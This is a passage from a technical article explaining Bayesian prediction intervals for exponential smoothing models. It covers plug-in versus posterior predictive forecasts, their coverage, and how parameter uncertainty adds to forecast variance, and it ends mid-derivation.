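# Bayesian prediction intervals for exponential smoothing: from MCMC draws to forecast distributions and their coverage

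## Exponential smoothing as a probability model

Exponential smoothing is a family of methods for forecasting a series of numbers recorded at regular intervals, such as a shop's weekly sales. The forecaster keeps a running estimate of the series' current level, and where needed its trend and seasonal pattern, and revises these estimates a little after each new observation. Gardner (2005), in *Exponential smoothing*, traces the idea to Robert G. Brown, an analyst for the US Navy who in 1944 worked on a device for tracking submarines and later applied the same arithmetic to the demand for spare parts. Charles Holt, also with Navy support, developed versions for trend and season during the 1950s. Winters tested them on real data in a 1960 article, and they became known as the Holt-Winters methods.

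These early methods gave one number for each future period. A manager deciding how much stock to hold also needs to know how far the outcome may stray from that number. A forecast distribution, which is a probability distribution for the future observation, provides this information, but a rule for updating a level cannot produce one by itself. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) therefore distinguishes a forecasting method, which is a formula for computing a forecast from past data, from a model, which is a mathematical description of how the data arise. *Local and Global Trend Bayesian Exponential Smoothing Models* (Smyl, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual practice as estimating the model's unknown quantities and plugging the estimates into the forecasting equations. The Bayesian alternative uses the same model but averages the forecast over many sets of values for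 those quantities, weighting each set by its plausibility given the data.

### From a rule to a model

Suppose a shop sells 104, 98, 106 and 101 units of a product in four successive weeks, and the forecaster starts with a level of 100. The forecast for week 1 is then 100, and the forecast error is 4. Simple exponential smoothing, the version without trend or season, moves the level part of the way towards each new observation. If the weight α (alpha) is 0.5, the level rises by half the error to 102, which becomes the forecast for week 2. The table continues the calculation for the remaining weeks and repeats it with α = 0.2.

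| Week | Sales | Forecast (α = 0.5) | Error | New level | Forecast (α = 0.2) | Error | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | 100 | 4 | 102 | 100 | 4 | 100.80 |
| 2 | 98 | 102 | −4 | 100 | 100.80 | −2.80 | 100.24 |
| 3 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 103 | 100.24 | 5.76 | 101.39 |
| 4 | 101 | 103 | −2 | 102 | 101.39 | −0.39 | 101.31 |

The final level of 102 in the first calculation is a weighted average of the four weekly values and the starting level. Week 4 has weight 0.5, week 3 has 0.25, week 2 has 0.125, and week 1 and the starting level have 0.0625 each. The method is called exponential smoothing because the weights shrink exponentially with age.

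Turning this rule into a model takes one further assumption, about the errors. Write $y_t$ for the observation in period $t$, $\ell_t$ for the level at the end of that period and $e_t$ for the one-step-ahead forecast error. In the form that OTexts' *Innovations state space models for exponential smoothing* gives, the model is

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + \alpha e_t,$$

where the $e_t$ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The first equation describes what the forecaster observes: last period's level plus a surprise. The second describes how the level moves. Statisticians call the surprise $e_t$ an innovation, and because the same innovation appears in both equations they speak of a single source of error. A share α of each surprise stays in the level for good and the rest vanishes after one period. In the shop, some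 of the extra four customers in week 1 have become regulars and the others were passing through.

With α = 0 the level never moves and the observations scatter independently around it. With α = 1 each forecast error shifts the level by its full amount, so the series is a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The range that forecasters allow for α is partly a matter of convention. *Linear Innovations State Space Models*, a chapter of the 2008 book *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* by Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder, derives two ranges. If α lies between 0 and 1, the new level is a weighted average of the old level and the latest observation. The wider range, between 0 and 2, is also mathematically sound because old observations still lose their influence. Practitioners mostly use the narrower one. The choice directly affects a Bayesian analysis,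 because the prior gives zero probability to values outside the permitted range.

A trend needs one more state, the growth per period $b_t$, and one more smoothing parameter, β (beta):

$$y_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + e_t, \qquad \ell_t = \ell_{t-1} + b_{t-1} + \alpha e_t, \qquad b_t = b_{t-1} + \beta e_t.$$

If the level is 100 and growth is 2, the forecast is 102, and sales of 106 give an innovation of 4. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the new level is 104 and the new growth rate is 2.4. (Many textbooks use a different trend weight, β* = β/α, so a published "beta" may mean either.) For seasonal data with $m$ periods in a year, Snyder, Ord and Koehler (1997), in *Prediction Intervals for ARIMA Models*, add the seasonal value from the same period a year earlier, $s_{t-m}$, to the first equation. They update it by $s_t = s_{t-m} + \gamma e_t$, where γ (gamma) is the third smoothing parameter. The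 same innovation updates every state in a given period, however many states the model has.

In these versions the typical size of an error is the same whatever the level. The innovation can instead be a percentage of the level, so that $y_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + e_t)$ and $\ell_t = \ell_{t-1}(1 + \alpha e_t)$. With a standard deviation of 4 per cent, errors are typically around 4 units when the level is 100 and 8 units when it is 200. OTexts notes that, with the same smoothing parameters, the two forms of error give the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals.

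### One pass through the data

The simple model has three unknowns: α, the starting level $\ell_0$ and the standard deviation σ. The trend model adds β and the starting growth rate $b_0$. Seasonal models have many more, because every season needs a starting value. Ord, Koehler and Snyder (1995), in *Estimation and Prediction for a Class of Dynamic Nonlinear Statistical Models*, counted 17 for the Holt-Winters model on monthly data, excluding σ: three smoothing parameters, a level, a growth rate and twelve seasonal values.

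The list omits the later states $\ell_1, \ell_2, \dots, \ell_n$ because α, $\ell_0$ and the data determine them, and the whole method depends on this. Given values for α and $\ell_0$, the first observation gives the first innovation, $e_1 = y_1 - \ell_0$. That innovation gives $\ell_1$, which together with the second observation gives $e_2$, and so on to the end of the series. Ord and colleagues proved the general result that, in both linear and non-linear models, every later state is fixed given the starting states and the data. In the table above, for example, starting from 100 with α = 0.5 always gives a level of 102 after week 4.

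The same pass delivers the likelihood, which is the probability density that the model, with the proposed values in it, assigns to the data that actually occurred. Given everything up to period $t-1$, the observation $y_t$ has a normal distribution with mean $\ell_{t-1}$ and variance $\sigma^2$, so its density is simply the density of the innovation $e_t$. Multiplying over all $n$ periods gives

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \alpha, \ell_0, \sigma) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-n/2}\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2\Big).$$

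For a given σ, the smaller the sum of a set of values' squared one-step errors, the higher its likelihood. In the shop example that sum is 72 for α = 0.5 and about 57.2 for α = 0.2. If σ is 4, the data are about 1.6 times as probable under α = 0.2 as under α = 0.5, which is weak evidence, as one would expect from four weeks of sales. One short loop computes both how well a set of values fits and what level it implies for today, so a computer can try many thousands of sets.

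Models with several sources of error, such as the one Muth proposed for simple smoothing in 1960, give the level its own random shock, separate from the observation noise. A high value in one week may then reflect a higher level or only noise, and the data cannot fully distinguish the two. The level therefore remains uncertain even when every parameter is known exactly, and the forecaster needs a further algorithm, usually the Kalman filter, to track its probability distribution.

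The starting state remains an awkward part of the single-source model. Some series, such as sales of a new product, begin when the underlying process does, but most, such as measures of an economy, begin long after it. Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder observe in their chapter that in both cases one may condition on the states at time zero, that is, treat them as fixed but unknown numbers. An error in the starting level then fades at a rate that α controls. Snyder (1988) derived the general expression in *Statistical Foundations of Exponential Smoothing*. For the simple model, it implies that a fraction $(1-\alpha)^n$ of the original error is left after $n$ periods. With α = 0.5 and 20 observations, that is about one part in a million. With α = 0.05 it is 36 per cent, so a poor starting value still distorts the forecast.

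To save computing time, forecasters once set the starting states with a rule of thumb from Winters and searched over only the three smoothing parameters. Computing time is no longer much of an obstacle. In statsmodels' *ETS models*, the guide to a widely used Python library, the default is to fit the starting states and smoothing parameters together by maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the data have the highest density. A Bayesian analysis also treats the starting states as parameters, but keeps the whole range of plausible values instead of the single best set.

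Gardner credits the starting point of the single-source formulation to Snyder, who published a linear version in 1985. The most popular form of Holt-Winters, in which seasonal swings grow in proportion to the level, is not linear, and it had no satisfactory model until Ord, Koehler and Snyder found one in a working paper later published as Ord et al. (1997). *A state space framework for automatic forecasting using exponential smoothing methods* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2000; journal version 2002) extended the construction to twelve smoothing methods, each with an additive and a percentage error. Johnston argued in 2000 that the single-source version of simple smoothing was an estimation procedure and not a model. Snyder and co-authors answered that it and the two-error model were both special cases of a more general one. Johnston's objection concerns how to interpret the equations,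 and the likelihood follows from them either way.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian inference describes uncertainty about the unknowns with probability distributions. The prior distribution expresses what the forecaster considers plausible before seeing the series, for instance that α is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The likelihood measures how well each set of values accounts for the data. Their product, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, is the posterior distribution:

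$$p(\alpha, \ell_0, \sigma \mid y_1,\dots,y_n) \propto p(\alpha, \ell_0, \sigma)\; p(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid \alpha, \ell_0, \sigma).$$

In a simplified version of the shop example, α can only be 0.2 or 0.5, and $\ell_0$ = 100 and σ = 4 are known. If the forecaster gives the two values equal prior probability, the likelihood ratio of 1.6 leads to posterior probabilities of 61 per cent for α = 0.2 and 39 per cent for α = 0.5. A forecaster who has seen similar products and starts with 80 per cent on α = 0.5 ends up with 72 per cent on it. With only four observations, the posterior depends heavily on the prior. Each value of α also gives a single final level, 101.3 for α = 0.2 and 102.0 for α = 0.5, so uncertainty about the current level comes entirely from uncertainty about the parameters and the starting state.

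When the unknowns are continuous, the posterior rarely has a convenient formula, so forecasters sample from it. In *Bayesian Exponential Smoothing*, Forbes, Snyder and Sharmi did this for the single-source model to obtain distributions for both the parameters and the forecasts.

### Three kinds of interval

People who report a range may mean different things by it, and confusing them leads to badly wrong forecasts. If a product's level never moves (α = 0), σ = 4 is known, and 25 weeks of sales average 102, then the standard error of that average is 4/√25 = 0.8, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the level runs from 100.4 to 103.6. The level here is a fixed number, and the 95 per cent is a property of the procedure. If we repeatedly drew 25 weeks of data and computed the interval each time, 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the true level.

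A 95 per cent Bayesian credible interval contains an unknown quantity with probability 95 per cent, given the data. With a flat prior, which favours no value of the level over another, the interval for next week's expected sales is again 100.4 to 103.6. The two ranges agree because this example is so simple. When α is positive and unknown, next week's expected sales equal the latest level $\ell_n$, which depends on all the data and on uncertain parameters, so the two ranges need not match.

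A prediction interval has to cover the shop's actual sales, which in Chatfield's account are still random at the time of the forecast, so neither range can serve as one. The forecast variance is the variance of a single week's innovation plus the variance from uncertainty about the level, 16 + 0.64. The 95 per cent prediction interval therefore runs from 94.0 to 110.0, about five times as wide as the interval for the expected value, 100.4 to 103.6. A manager who took the narrower interval for a prediction interval would find only about 30 per cent of future weeks inside it. More data would make the mistake worse, because with 2,500 weeks the interval for the expected value shrinks to 0.16 on either side, while the prediction interval still extends 7.84.

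## Plug-in forecasts and posterior predictive forecasts

The interval from 94.0 to 110.0 for the shop's next week depended on knowing σ and α, so only the level was uncertain. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate all three from the same series. The plug-in forecast and the Bayesian forecast treat the resulting uncertainty differently.

### Definitions

Let θ stand for all the unknowns together (the smoothing parameters, the starting states and σ), $y$ for the observed series and $\tilde y$ for a future observation. For any particular θ, the model already supplies a forecast distribution $p(\tilde y \mid y, \theta)$. For next week's sales in simple exponential smoothing, it is a normal distribution centred on the current level that θ implies, with variance σ². The plug-in forecast is the distribution at the estimated values $\hat\theta$, usually the maximum likelihood estimates:

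$$p(\tilde y \mid y, \hat\theta).$$

Tian, Nordman and Meeker (2020), in *Methods to Compute Prediction Intervals*, record two other names for this approach, the naive method and the estimative method. The posterior predictive forecast uses the whole posterior distribution instead of $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid y, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid y)\, d\theta.$$

The integral is a mixture: an average of the plug-in forecast distributions for all possible values of θ, weighted by their posterior density. Textbooks often write $p(\tilde y \mid \theta)$ for the first factor because they assume that the data carry no further information about the future once θ is known. In exponential smoothing the data also determine the current level, so $y$ has to stay in the formula, as it does in Snyder and colleagues' version for these models.

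The simplified shop, in which α can only be 0.2 or 0.5, makes the mixture easy to see. After four weeks the posterior probabilities were 61 and 39 per cent, and the two values of α implied current levels of 101.3 and 102.0. With σ = 4, the posterior predictive distribution for week 5 is therefore 61 per cent of a normal curve centred on 101.3 plus 39 per cent of one centred on 102.0, each with variance 16. Its variance follows from a general rule:

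$$\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\tilde y \mid y,\theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathrm{E}(\tilde y \mid y,\theta)\big],$$

where the outer mean and variance run over the posterior distribution of θ. The first term is the average noise, here 16. The second measures how far the candidate values of θ disagree about the centre of the forecast, here 0.11. A plug-in forecast has no second term. In this example the loss is trivial, since the two candidate levels lie close together and σ is known, but the term can grow with the forecast horizon.

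Even after a full Bayesian analysis, putting the posterior mean of each parameter into the forecasting equations gives a plug-in forecast, because it uses one value of θ. In the shop the posterior mean of α is 0.32, and running that value through the data gives a single normal curve centred on 101.7. The mixture is centred on 101.6 and has a slightly larger spread. The centres differ because the current level is not a linear function of α, so the level at the average α is not the average of the levels. The slides *BDA lecture 3*, from a course on Bayesian data analysis, show the contrast for a normal model, with one curve drawn at the posterior mean and then a bundle of curves with different centres and widths, one for each posterior draw. For normal data with an unknown mean, George, Liang and Xu (2006) show in *Improved minimax predictive densities under Kullback–Leibler loss* that the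 posterior predictive distribution does not match the plug-in distribution for any value of the mean, unless the prior puts all its probability on a single value.

Many published forecasts are posterior predictive for some unknowns and plug-in for the rest. In their simulation method for the Holt-Winters model, Snyder and colleagues averaged over the smoothing parameters and σ but fixed the starting states at their estimates. This changed their results little, because errors in the starting states usually fade. The same insensitivity had made the computation unstable when there were twelve seasons. Pure plug-in intervals also remain in use. In *Lead-Time Simple Exponential Smoothing as a Configurable, Uncertainty-Aware Framework for Adaptive Radiotherapy*, Boyd and Tomé (2026) forecast the radiation dose that a patient's organs will receive over the rest of treatment. They set α in advance,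 estimate the level and σ from the patient's own series, and state that their interval leaves out the uncertainty in the estimates.

### The constant-level case

For most exponential smoothing models the integral has no closed form. When α is known to be 0, however, the model reduces to a constant level plus noise, $y_t = \ell_0 + e_t$, and the integral can be done by hand. The usual prior for the two unknowns, $\ell_0$ and σ², is a density proportional to 1/σ², which is flat in $\ell_0$ and in log σ.

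Let $\bar y$ be the average of the $n$ observations and $s$ their standard deviation, computed with the divisor $n-1$. The derivation in *BDA lecture 3* starts from the product of prior and likelihood:

$$p(\ell_0, \sigma^2 \mid y) \propto \sigma^{-n-2} \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\big[(n-1)s^2 + n(\bar y - \ell_0)^2\big]\Big).$$

This splits into two parts. Given σ, the level has a normal posterior with mean $\bar y$ and variance σ²/n. The posterior of σ² itself is a scaled inverse chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, a skewed distribution around s² that becomes narrower as data accumulate. Averaging over the level first adds its variance to the noise, so that, for a given σ, the next observation has a normal distribution with mean $\bar y$ and variance σ²(1 + 1/n). Averaging that over σ blends normal curves of many widths, and the blend is a Student t distribution:

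$$\tilde y \mid y \;\sim\; t_{n-1}\Big(\bar y,\; s^2\big(1+\tfrac1n\big)\Big).$$

The t distribution looks like a normal curve with heavier tails, because larger values of σ remain plausible given the data.

The shop's four weeks of sales, 104, 98, 106 and 101, have mean 102.25 and s = 3.5. The 97.5 per cent point of a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is 3.18, so the 95 per cent posterior predictive interval extends 3.18 × 3.5 × √1.25 ≈ 12.5 units on either side of the mean, from 89.8 to 114.7. The plug-in interval uses the maximum likelihood estimate of σ, which divides by $n$ instead of $n-1$ and equals 3.03. This interval runs from 96.3 to 108.2, less than half the width of the posterior predictive interval.

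Whatever the true level and σ are, $(\tilde y - \bar y)/(s\sqrt{1+1/n})$ has a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The posterior predictive interval therefore contains the next observation with probability exactly 95 per cent. The plug-in interval's coverage is the probability that a t variable with $n-1$ degrees of freedom lies within $1.96\sqrt{(n-1)/(n+1)}$ of zero.

| Observations | Plug-in half-width | Posterior predictive half-width | Plug-in coverage |
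|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.70s | 3.56s | 77.4% |
| 10 | 1.86s | 2.37s | 89.0% |
| 20 | 1.91s | 2.14s | 92.2% |
| 50 | 1.94s | 2.03s | 93.9% |
| 100 | 1.95s | 1.99s | 94.5% |

Most of the shortfall comes from plugging in an estimate of σ. With ten observations and σ known, the plug-in interval ignores only the uncertainty about the level and covers 93.8 per cent. Duke University's *Notes 13. Prediction* give the same calculation for five observations, with coverage of 93 per cent. Replacing σ by s lowers coverage for ten observations to 90.6 per cent, because s is sometimes far too small. The maximum likelihood estimate is smaller still and lowers it to 89.0 per cent. Under this prior the posterior mean of σ² for ten observations is 9s²/7, and a normal interval with that variance has a half-width of 2.22s and covers 93.7 per cent. This is still too low because the variance is roughly right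 but the normal curve's tails are too thin.

In the last rows of the table, going from 50 observations to 100 halves the gap to 95 per cent, from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Tian and colleagues report that, in general and under certain regularity conditions, the coverage error of the plug-in method is of order 1/n, and *Predicting the Number of Future Events* (2020) repeats this result for continuous outcomes. The gain from averaging therefore depends heavily on the length of the series. The plug-in method would lose about one point of coverage for four years of monthly data on a constant level, and six points for a product with ten weeks of history.

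If α is some other known value, the model is still linear in the starting level, and the forecast distribution is still a t distribution, but with a different scale. This no longer holds when α is unknown, because the forecast depends on α non-linearly. Snyder and colleagues call an exact analytic solution intractable for that reason, so the forecaster has to approximate the integral, usually by simulation.

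### The argument for averaging

The case for the posterior predictive distribution starts from three premises:

1. The model holds. Some value of θ exists for which the equations generated the observed series and will generate the future.
2. The prior is acceptable. The forecaster is willing to describe what was known about θ before the data by a probability distribution, and this is the distribution.
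3. The forecast should be the probability of future values given the data that actually occurred.

The posterior predictive distribution follows from the model and the prior by the rules of probability. Together they assign a probability density to every combination of unknowns, data and future, namely $p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta)\,p(\tilde y \mid y, \theta)$. Dividing by the density of the observed data, $p(y)$, gives the joint distribution of $\tilde y$ and $\theta$ given $y$, which equals $p(\tilde y \mid y, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)$. The forecaster needs only $\tilde y$, so integrating over $\theta$ gives the forecast distribution $p(\tilde y \mid y) = \int p(\tilde y \mid y, \theta)\,p(\theta \mid y)\,d\theta$. Duke University's notes go through these steps for discrete variables, where every integral is a sum. Someone who accepts the model and the prior but reports the plug-in forecast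 is acting as if the posterior put all its probability on $\hat\theta$, a certainty the data have not justified. Tian and colleagues trace the reasoning to a 1774 memoir in which Laplace derived a predictive distribution for counts of successes, though outside a few families with convenient formulas it had little practical use before statisticians rediscovered MCMC in the late 1980s.

A guarantee about coverage follows directly. Suppose nature draws θ from the prior, then draws a series and its next value from the model, and the forecaster computes a 95 per cent posterior predictive interval from the series alone. For each particular series, the probability that the next value lies inside the interval is 95 per cent, because that is how the forecaster built it. Averaging over all the series that could have occurred leaves the figure at 95 per cent:

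$$P(\tilde y \in I(y)) = \mathrm{E}_y\big[P(\tilde y \in I(y) \mid y)\big] = 0.95.$$

The result holds for a series of three observations as well as for one of three hundred, and for any prior that is a genuine probability distribution. The 1/σ² prior is not one, because its total probability is infinite and parameters cannot be drawn from it. This does not matter in the constant-level case, where the coverage is 95 per cent for every combination of level and σ.

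The word "exact" has two meanings here. Forbes and colleagues describe the prediction distributions from Bayesian exponential smoothing as exact in small samples, meaning that they are calculated from the model and the prior without any large-sample approximation. Tian and colleagues call an interval exact if its coverage equals the nominal level at every fixed value of the parameters. The constant-level interval is exact in both senses, but Bayesian intervals are generally exact only in the first sense.

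The other main consequence concerns the whole forecast distribution, not just one interval. Aitchison proved it in 1975, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far a forecast density $q$ lies from the true one:

$$\int p(\tilde y \mid \theta)\, \log\frac{p(\tilde y \mid \theta)}{q(\tilde y)}\, d\tilde y.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average, over outcomes drawn from the true distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between the true density and the forecast density. It is zero if the two densities agree, and large when the forecast gives very little probability to things that happen fairly often. *Admissible predictive density estimation* (Brown, George and Xu, 2008) states Aitchison's theorem that, for a proper prior, no forecast density has a smaller divergence, averaged over the prior and the data, than the posterior predictive density. The true density does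 not depend on the forecast, so minimising the average divergence means maximising the average log density that the forecast gives to the outcome. Given the observed series, the outcome follows the posterior predictive distribution, so forecasting with that distribution gives the highest expected log density.

Aitchison also showed, for normal data with a known variance, that the predictive density under a flat prior has a smaller expected divergence than the maximum likelihood plug-in at every true mean, so here the advantage does not depend on averaging over a prior. For a constant level, the expected divergence is 1/(2n) for the plug-in and ½ log(1 + 1/n) for the predictive density. With ten observations these are 0.050 and 0.048, so the improvement is tiny. When σ is unknown, the improvement is larger. With ten observations, the expected divergence is 0.175 for the maximum likelihood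 plug-in and 0.104 for the t distribution, at any level and any σ, so the t forecast gives the outcome a density about 7 per cent higher, on a geometric average. Kuboki compares the two in general terms and reports that the plug-in fit can seriously understate the spread of the future observation and often has the higher expected divergence at all parameter values.

For normal means with a known variance, Brown and colleagues proved that every admissible forecasting method is a Bayesian predictive density for some prior, possibly one with infinite total probability. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well at every true mean and better at some. A forecaster who judges by this divergence therefore has no reason to use a method outside the Bayesian class, although the theorem gives little help in choosing a prior.

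The ranking of plug-in and posterior predictive forecasts depends on the measure. *On predictive density estimation with additional information* (2017) considers the reverse divergence, which averages the log ratio over the forecast's own distribution instead of the true one. Under that measure, the best Bayesian forecast for a broad class of models, including the normal, is a plug-in density. The reverse divergence penalises a forecast more for spreading probability over values that rarely occur than for omitting values that do occur, which is the wrong priority for someone who has to hold stock against a surge in sales. Forecasters can also compare two methods on the ordinary divergence by scoring them against realised values, whereas the reverse divergence requires the true density.

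Computation can also be a reason to prefer a simpler forecast. *Bayes Extended Estimators for Curved Exponential Families* (2019) points out that the predictive density usually lies outside the model's own family of distributions and often has no explicit form. It proposes embedding the model in a wider family and plugging in the posterior mean of that family's parameters. This gives the best forecast within the wider family, although the full posterior predictive density is never worse on average. The compromise is less appealing when posterior draws are available, because simulating a future value for each draw already gives a sample from the posterior predictive distribution.

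### Objections

The coverage guarantee averages over the prior, but a forecaster faces only one series with one true θ. Suppose the shop's σ is known to be 4 and the forecaster's prior for a constant level is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 2. After four weeks, the formulas in Duke University's notes give an interval that extends 8.3 units either side of a point halfway between 100 and the average sales. If the true level is 100, this interval contains next week's sales 95.6 per cent of the time. Coverage is 95.0 per cent at a level of 102, 93.1 at 104 and only 79 at 110. Averaged over the prior, it is exactly 95 per cent. The plug-in interval covers 92 per cent at every level. So the Bayesian interval does better than the plug-in if the true level lies within about two prior standard deviations of 100, and much worse if the prior was badly wrong. A flat prior would give 95 per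 cent at every level in this example, but no prior is known to do this in general for more complicated models.

Tian and colleagues judge methods by their coverage at fixed parameter values. They include Bayesian intervals in their review because, under priors designed to carry little information, the coverage of these intervals has often been close to the nominal level. Short series are more difficult because the data have little power to correct the prior. The clearest evidence of this comes from meta-analysis, which combines several clinical trials of the same treatment. A prediction interval from a meta-analysis should contain the true effect in a new trial, and its width depends on how much the effect varies between trials, which is hard to judge from a handful of them. Hamaguchi, Noma and colleagues (2019), in *Frequentist performances of Bayesian prediction intervals for random-effects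 meta-analysis*, compared eleven priors for this variation, all meant to be uninformative, on 10,000 simulated data sets per scenario. With fewer than ten trials, none of the eleven kept its coverage accurate. Some intervals were too wide and others too narrow, and one prior gave coverage below 90 per cent in some scenarios. Two priors that differed only in one setting, 0.001 in one and 0.01 in the other, gave quite different results. With fifteen trials and enough variation between them, five of the priors did well.

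A sales series usually has more than ten observations, all of which bear directly on σ, so the same problem should be milder in exponential smoothing. It remains for parameters that the data barely constrain, such as the trend weight β in a short series or the seasonal starting values when there are only two years of data. Even a flat prior is not always a safe default when there are many unknowns. George and colleagues describe a 2001 result by Komaki that, when three or more normal means are forecast jointly, the flat-prior predictive density is worse at every true value than the predictive density under a prior that favours values near a chosen centre. The theorem assumes known variances, so it does not carry over directly to a monthly Holt-Winters model with its fourteen starting states. But the general advice to use priors that pull many poorly determined values together probably still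 applies.

Some statisticians reject the second premise because they regard θ as a fixed number to which probabilities do not apply. They can still avoid the plug-in interval. In the constant-level case, Fisher obtained an interval for a new normal observation in 1935 without a prior, and it is the same interval that the 1/σ² prior gives. Proschan derived it again in 1953 by the now standard repeated-sampling argument and suggested the name "prediction interval". For other models, Cox proposed in 1975 that forecasters calibrate the plug-in interval by estimating its true coverage and changing the nominal level to compensate. A later version by Beran estimates the coverage by simulating new data sets from the fitted model, and Tian and colleagues report that this reduces the coverage error from order 1/n to order 1/n². The case for allowing for estimation error is therefore stronger than the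 case for using a prior to do so. For exponential smoothing with several parameters, the Bayesian approach has the advantage that the same posterior draws can be used for every horizon and nominal level.

The most damaging objection is that the model may not hold. Kruschke (2013) writes in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian* that the posterior only shows which of the available parameter values are less bad than the others, and even the best may fit poorly. Snyder and colleagues quote Chatfield's list of reasons why prediction intervals come out too narrow: estimated parameters, non-normal innovations, outliers, a wrongly identified model, and a model that changes over time. Averaging over θ addresses only the first.

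These errors can differ greatly in size. Suppose the true α in the shop's model is 0.2, and a forecaster with 200 weeks of data wrongly assumes a constant level and uses the t interval. The correction for estimating the level multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/200, an increase of half a per cent. The slow movement of the level inflates the spread of the data, so s² averages 2.1σ². But the error of the sample mean as a forecast for week 201 has variance 3.5σ², so the variance behind the interval is about 40 per cent too small. With more data, the correction for parameter uncertainty shrinks towards zero and the mismatch grows, with the variance the interval should have approaching twice the average variance it does have.

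Boyd and Tomé found a similar pattern in real measurements. They tested their intervals on 340 series of daily organ doses, with a running mean (α = 0) as a benchmark. The intervals for the running mean and for the smallest positive values of α fell furthest short of their nominal coverage, and the shortfall grew with the number of treatments remaining.

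## How much each unknown adds to the forecast variance

When the model holds, a forecaster can start from the forecast variance for known parameters and work out almost by hand how much averaging over the posterior distribution changes it.

### Future innovations alone

In simple exponential smoothing, sales $h$ weeks ahead are today's level, plus the share α of every innovation that arrives in the meantime, plus the innovation of the target week itself:

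$$y_{n+h} = \ell_n + \alpha\,(e_{n+1} + \dots + e_{n+h-1}) + e_{n+h}.$$

The innovations are independent, so their variances add up to

$$\sigma^2\big[1 + (h-1)\alpha^2\big].$$

With σ = 10 and α = 0.3, the standard deviation is 10 one week ahead and 14.1 twelve weeks ahead. In the trend model, an innovation also changes the growth rate, and this change adds β to the forecast in every later week. An innovation that arrives $j$ weeks before the target week therefore moves it by α + βj, and the variance becomes

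$$\sigma^2\Big[1 + (h-1)\Big\{\alpha^2 + \alpha\beta h + \tfrac16\beta^2 h(2h-1)\Big\}\Big].$$

*Prediction Distributions and Intervals*, another chapter of the 2008 book by Hyndman, Koehler, Ord and Snyder, points out that this variance grows linearly with $h$ when β = 0 and with the cube of $h$ otherwise. A β of only 0.05 raises the twelve-week variance in the example from 199 to 524. Additive seasonality without a trend adds σ²γk(2α + γ) to the variance, where $k$ is the number of complete seasonal cycles before the target period, so this term increases once a year.

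In *Prediction Intervals for Exponential Smoothing State Space Models*, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues (2001) derived forecast variance formulas for fifteen models, which underlie nine smoothing methods. The chapter lists thirty models and recommends simulation for the fifteen without a formula. In eleven of those, the variance can be infinite at very long horizons, and forecasters then have to use quantiles.

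### Splitting the predictive variance

Given α, the starting level and σ, the forecast mean of simple smoothing is the current level $\ell_n$ at every horizon, because future innovations average zero. The forecast variance is the formula above. The rule that total variance is the average variance plus the variance of the averages then gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(y_{n+h}\mid y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\sigma^2\{1+(h-1)\alpha^2\}\mid y\big] + \mathrm{Var}(\ell_n\mid y).$$

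The first part is the noise term and the second is the centre term. The noise term grows with the horizon, while the centre term stays the same. The plug-in variance is the noise term computed from point estimates, and it leaves out the centre term.

The centre term has two sources, α and the starting level. Applying the same rule again separates them:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_n\mid y) = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\ell_n\mid\alpha,\sigma,y)\big] + \mathrm{Var}\big[\mathrm{E}(\ell_n\mid\alpha,\sigma,y)\big].$$

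The inner variance on the right comes from the starting level alone, and the inner mean varies because of α. Chaudhuri, Dustin and Clarke (2026) study expansions of this kind in *Uncertainty Quantification Via the Posterior Predictive Variance*. The model and the data fix the total, but each unknown's share can depend on the order in which the analyst takes them. The figures below come from taking α first, which is one reasonable way to divide the total.

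### The starting level

An error in the starting level has shrunk to a fraction $(1-\alpha)^{t-1}$ of its size when the model forecasts observation $t$. Early observations therefore carry most of the information about $\ell_0$. With a flat prior, and given α and σ, its posterior variance is σ² divided by the sum of the squares of these fractions. Multiplying by $(1-\alpha)^{2n}$ gives what is left of that variance in the current level:

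$$\mathrm{Var}(\ell_n\mid\alpha,\sigma,y) = \sigma^2\,\frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)\,(1-\alpha)^{2n}}{1-(1-\alpha)^{2n}}.$$

As α approaches 0, the expression tends to σ²/n, the term that appeared in the Student t interval for a constant level. The table gives the size of the expression in multiples of σ².

| α | 10 observations | 20 observations | 50 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
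| 0.05 | 0.054 | 0.014 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.026 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |
| 0.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

The starting level matters only if the level barely moves or the series is very short. Boyd and Tomé fix α in advance and re-estimate the starting level at each forecast origin by the corresponding least-squares calculation. Their printed formula divides by the sum of the fractions, but minimising the squared errors requires dividing by the sum of their squares. The two formulas agree when α = 0.

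### The smoothing parameter

Uncertainty about α affects both terms. The noise term depends on the posterior mean of α², which equals the square of α's posterior mean plus α's posterior variance. Suppose α has posterior mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.1, and σ is known to be 10. At $h$ = 12, the plug-in variance at α = 0.3 is 100 × (1 + 11 × 0.09) = 199. The posterior mean of α² is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the noise term is 100 × (1 + 11 × 0.10) = 210.

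The centre term depends on the recent errors. Differentiating the smoothing equation shows that a small change in α moves the current level by that change times

$$e_n + (1-\alpha)e_{n-1} + (1-\alpha)^2 e_{n-2} + \dots$$

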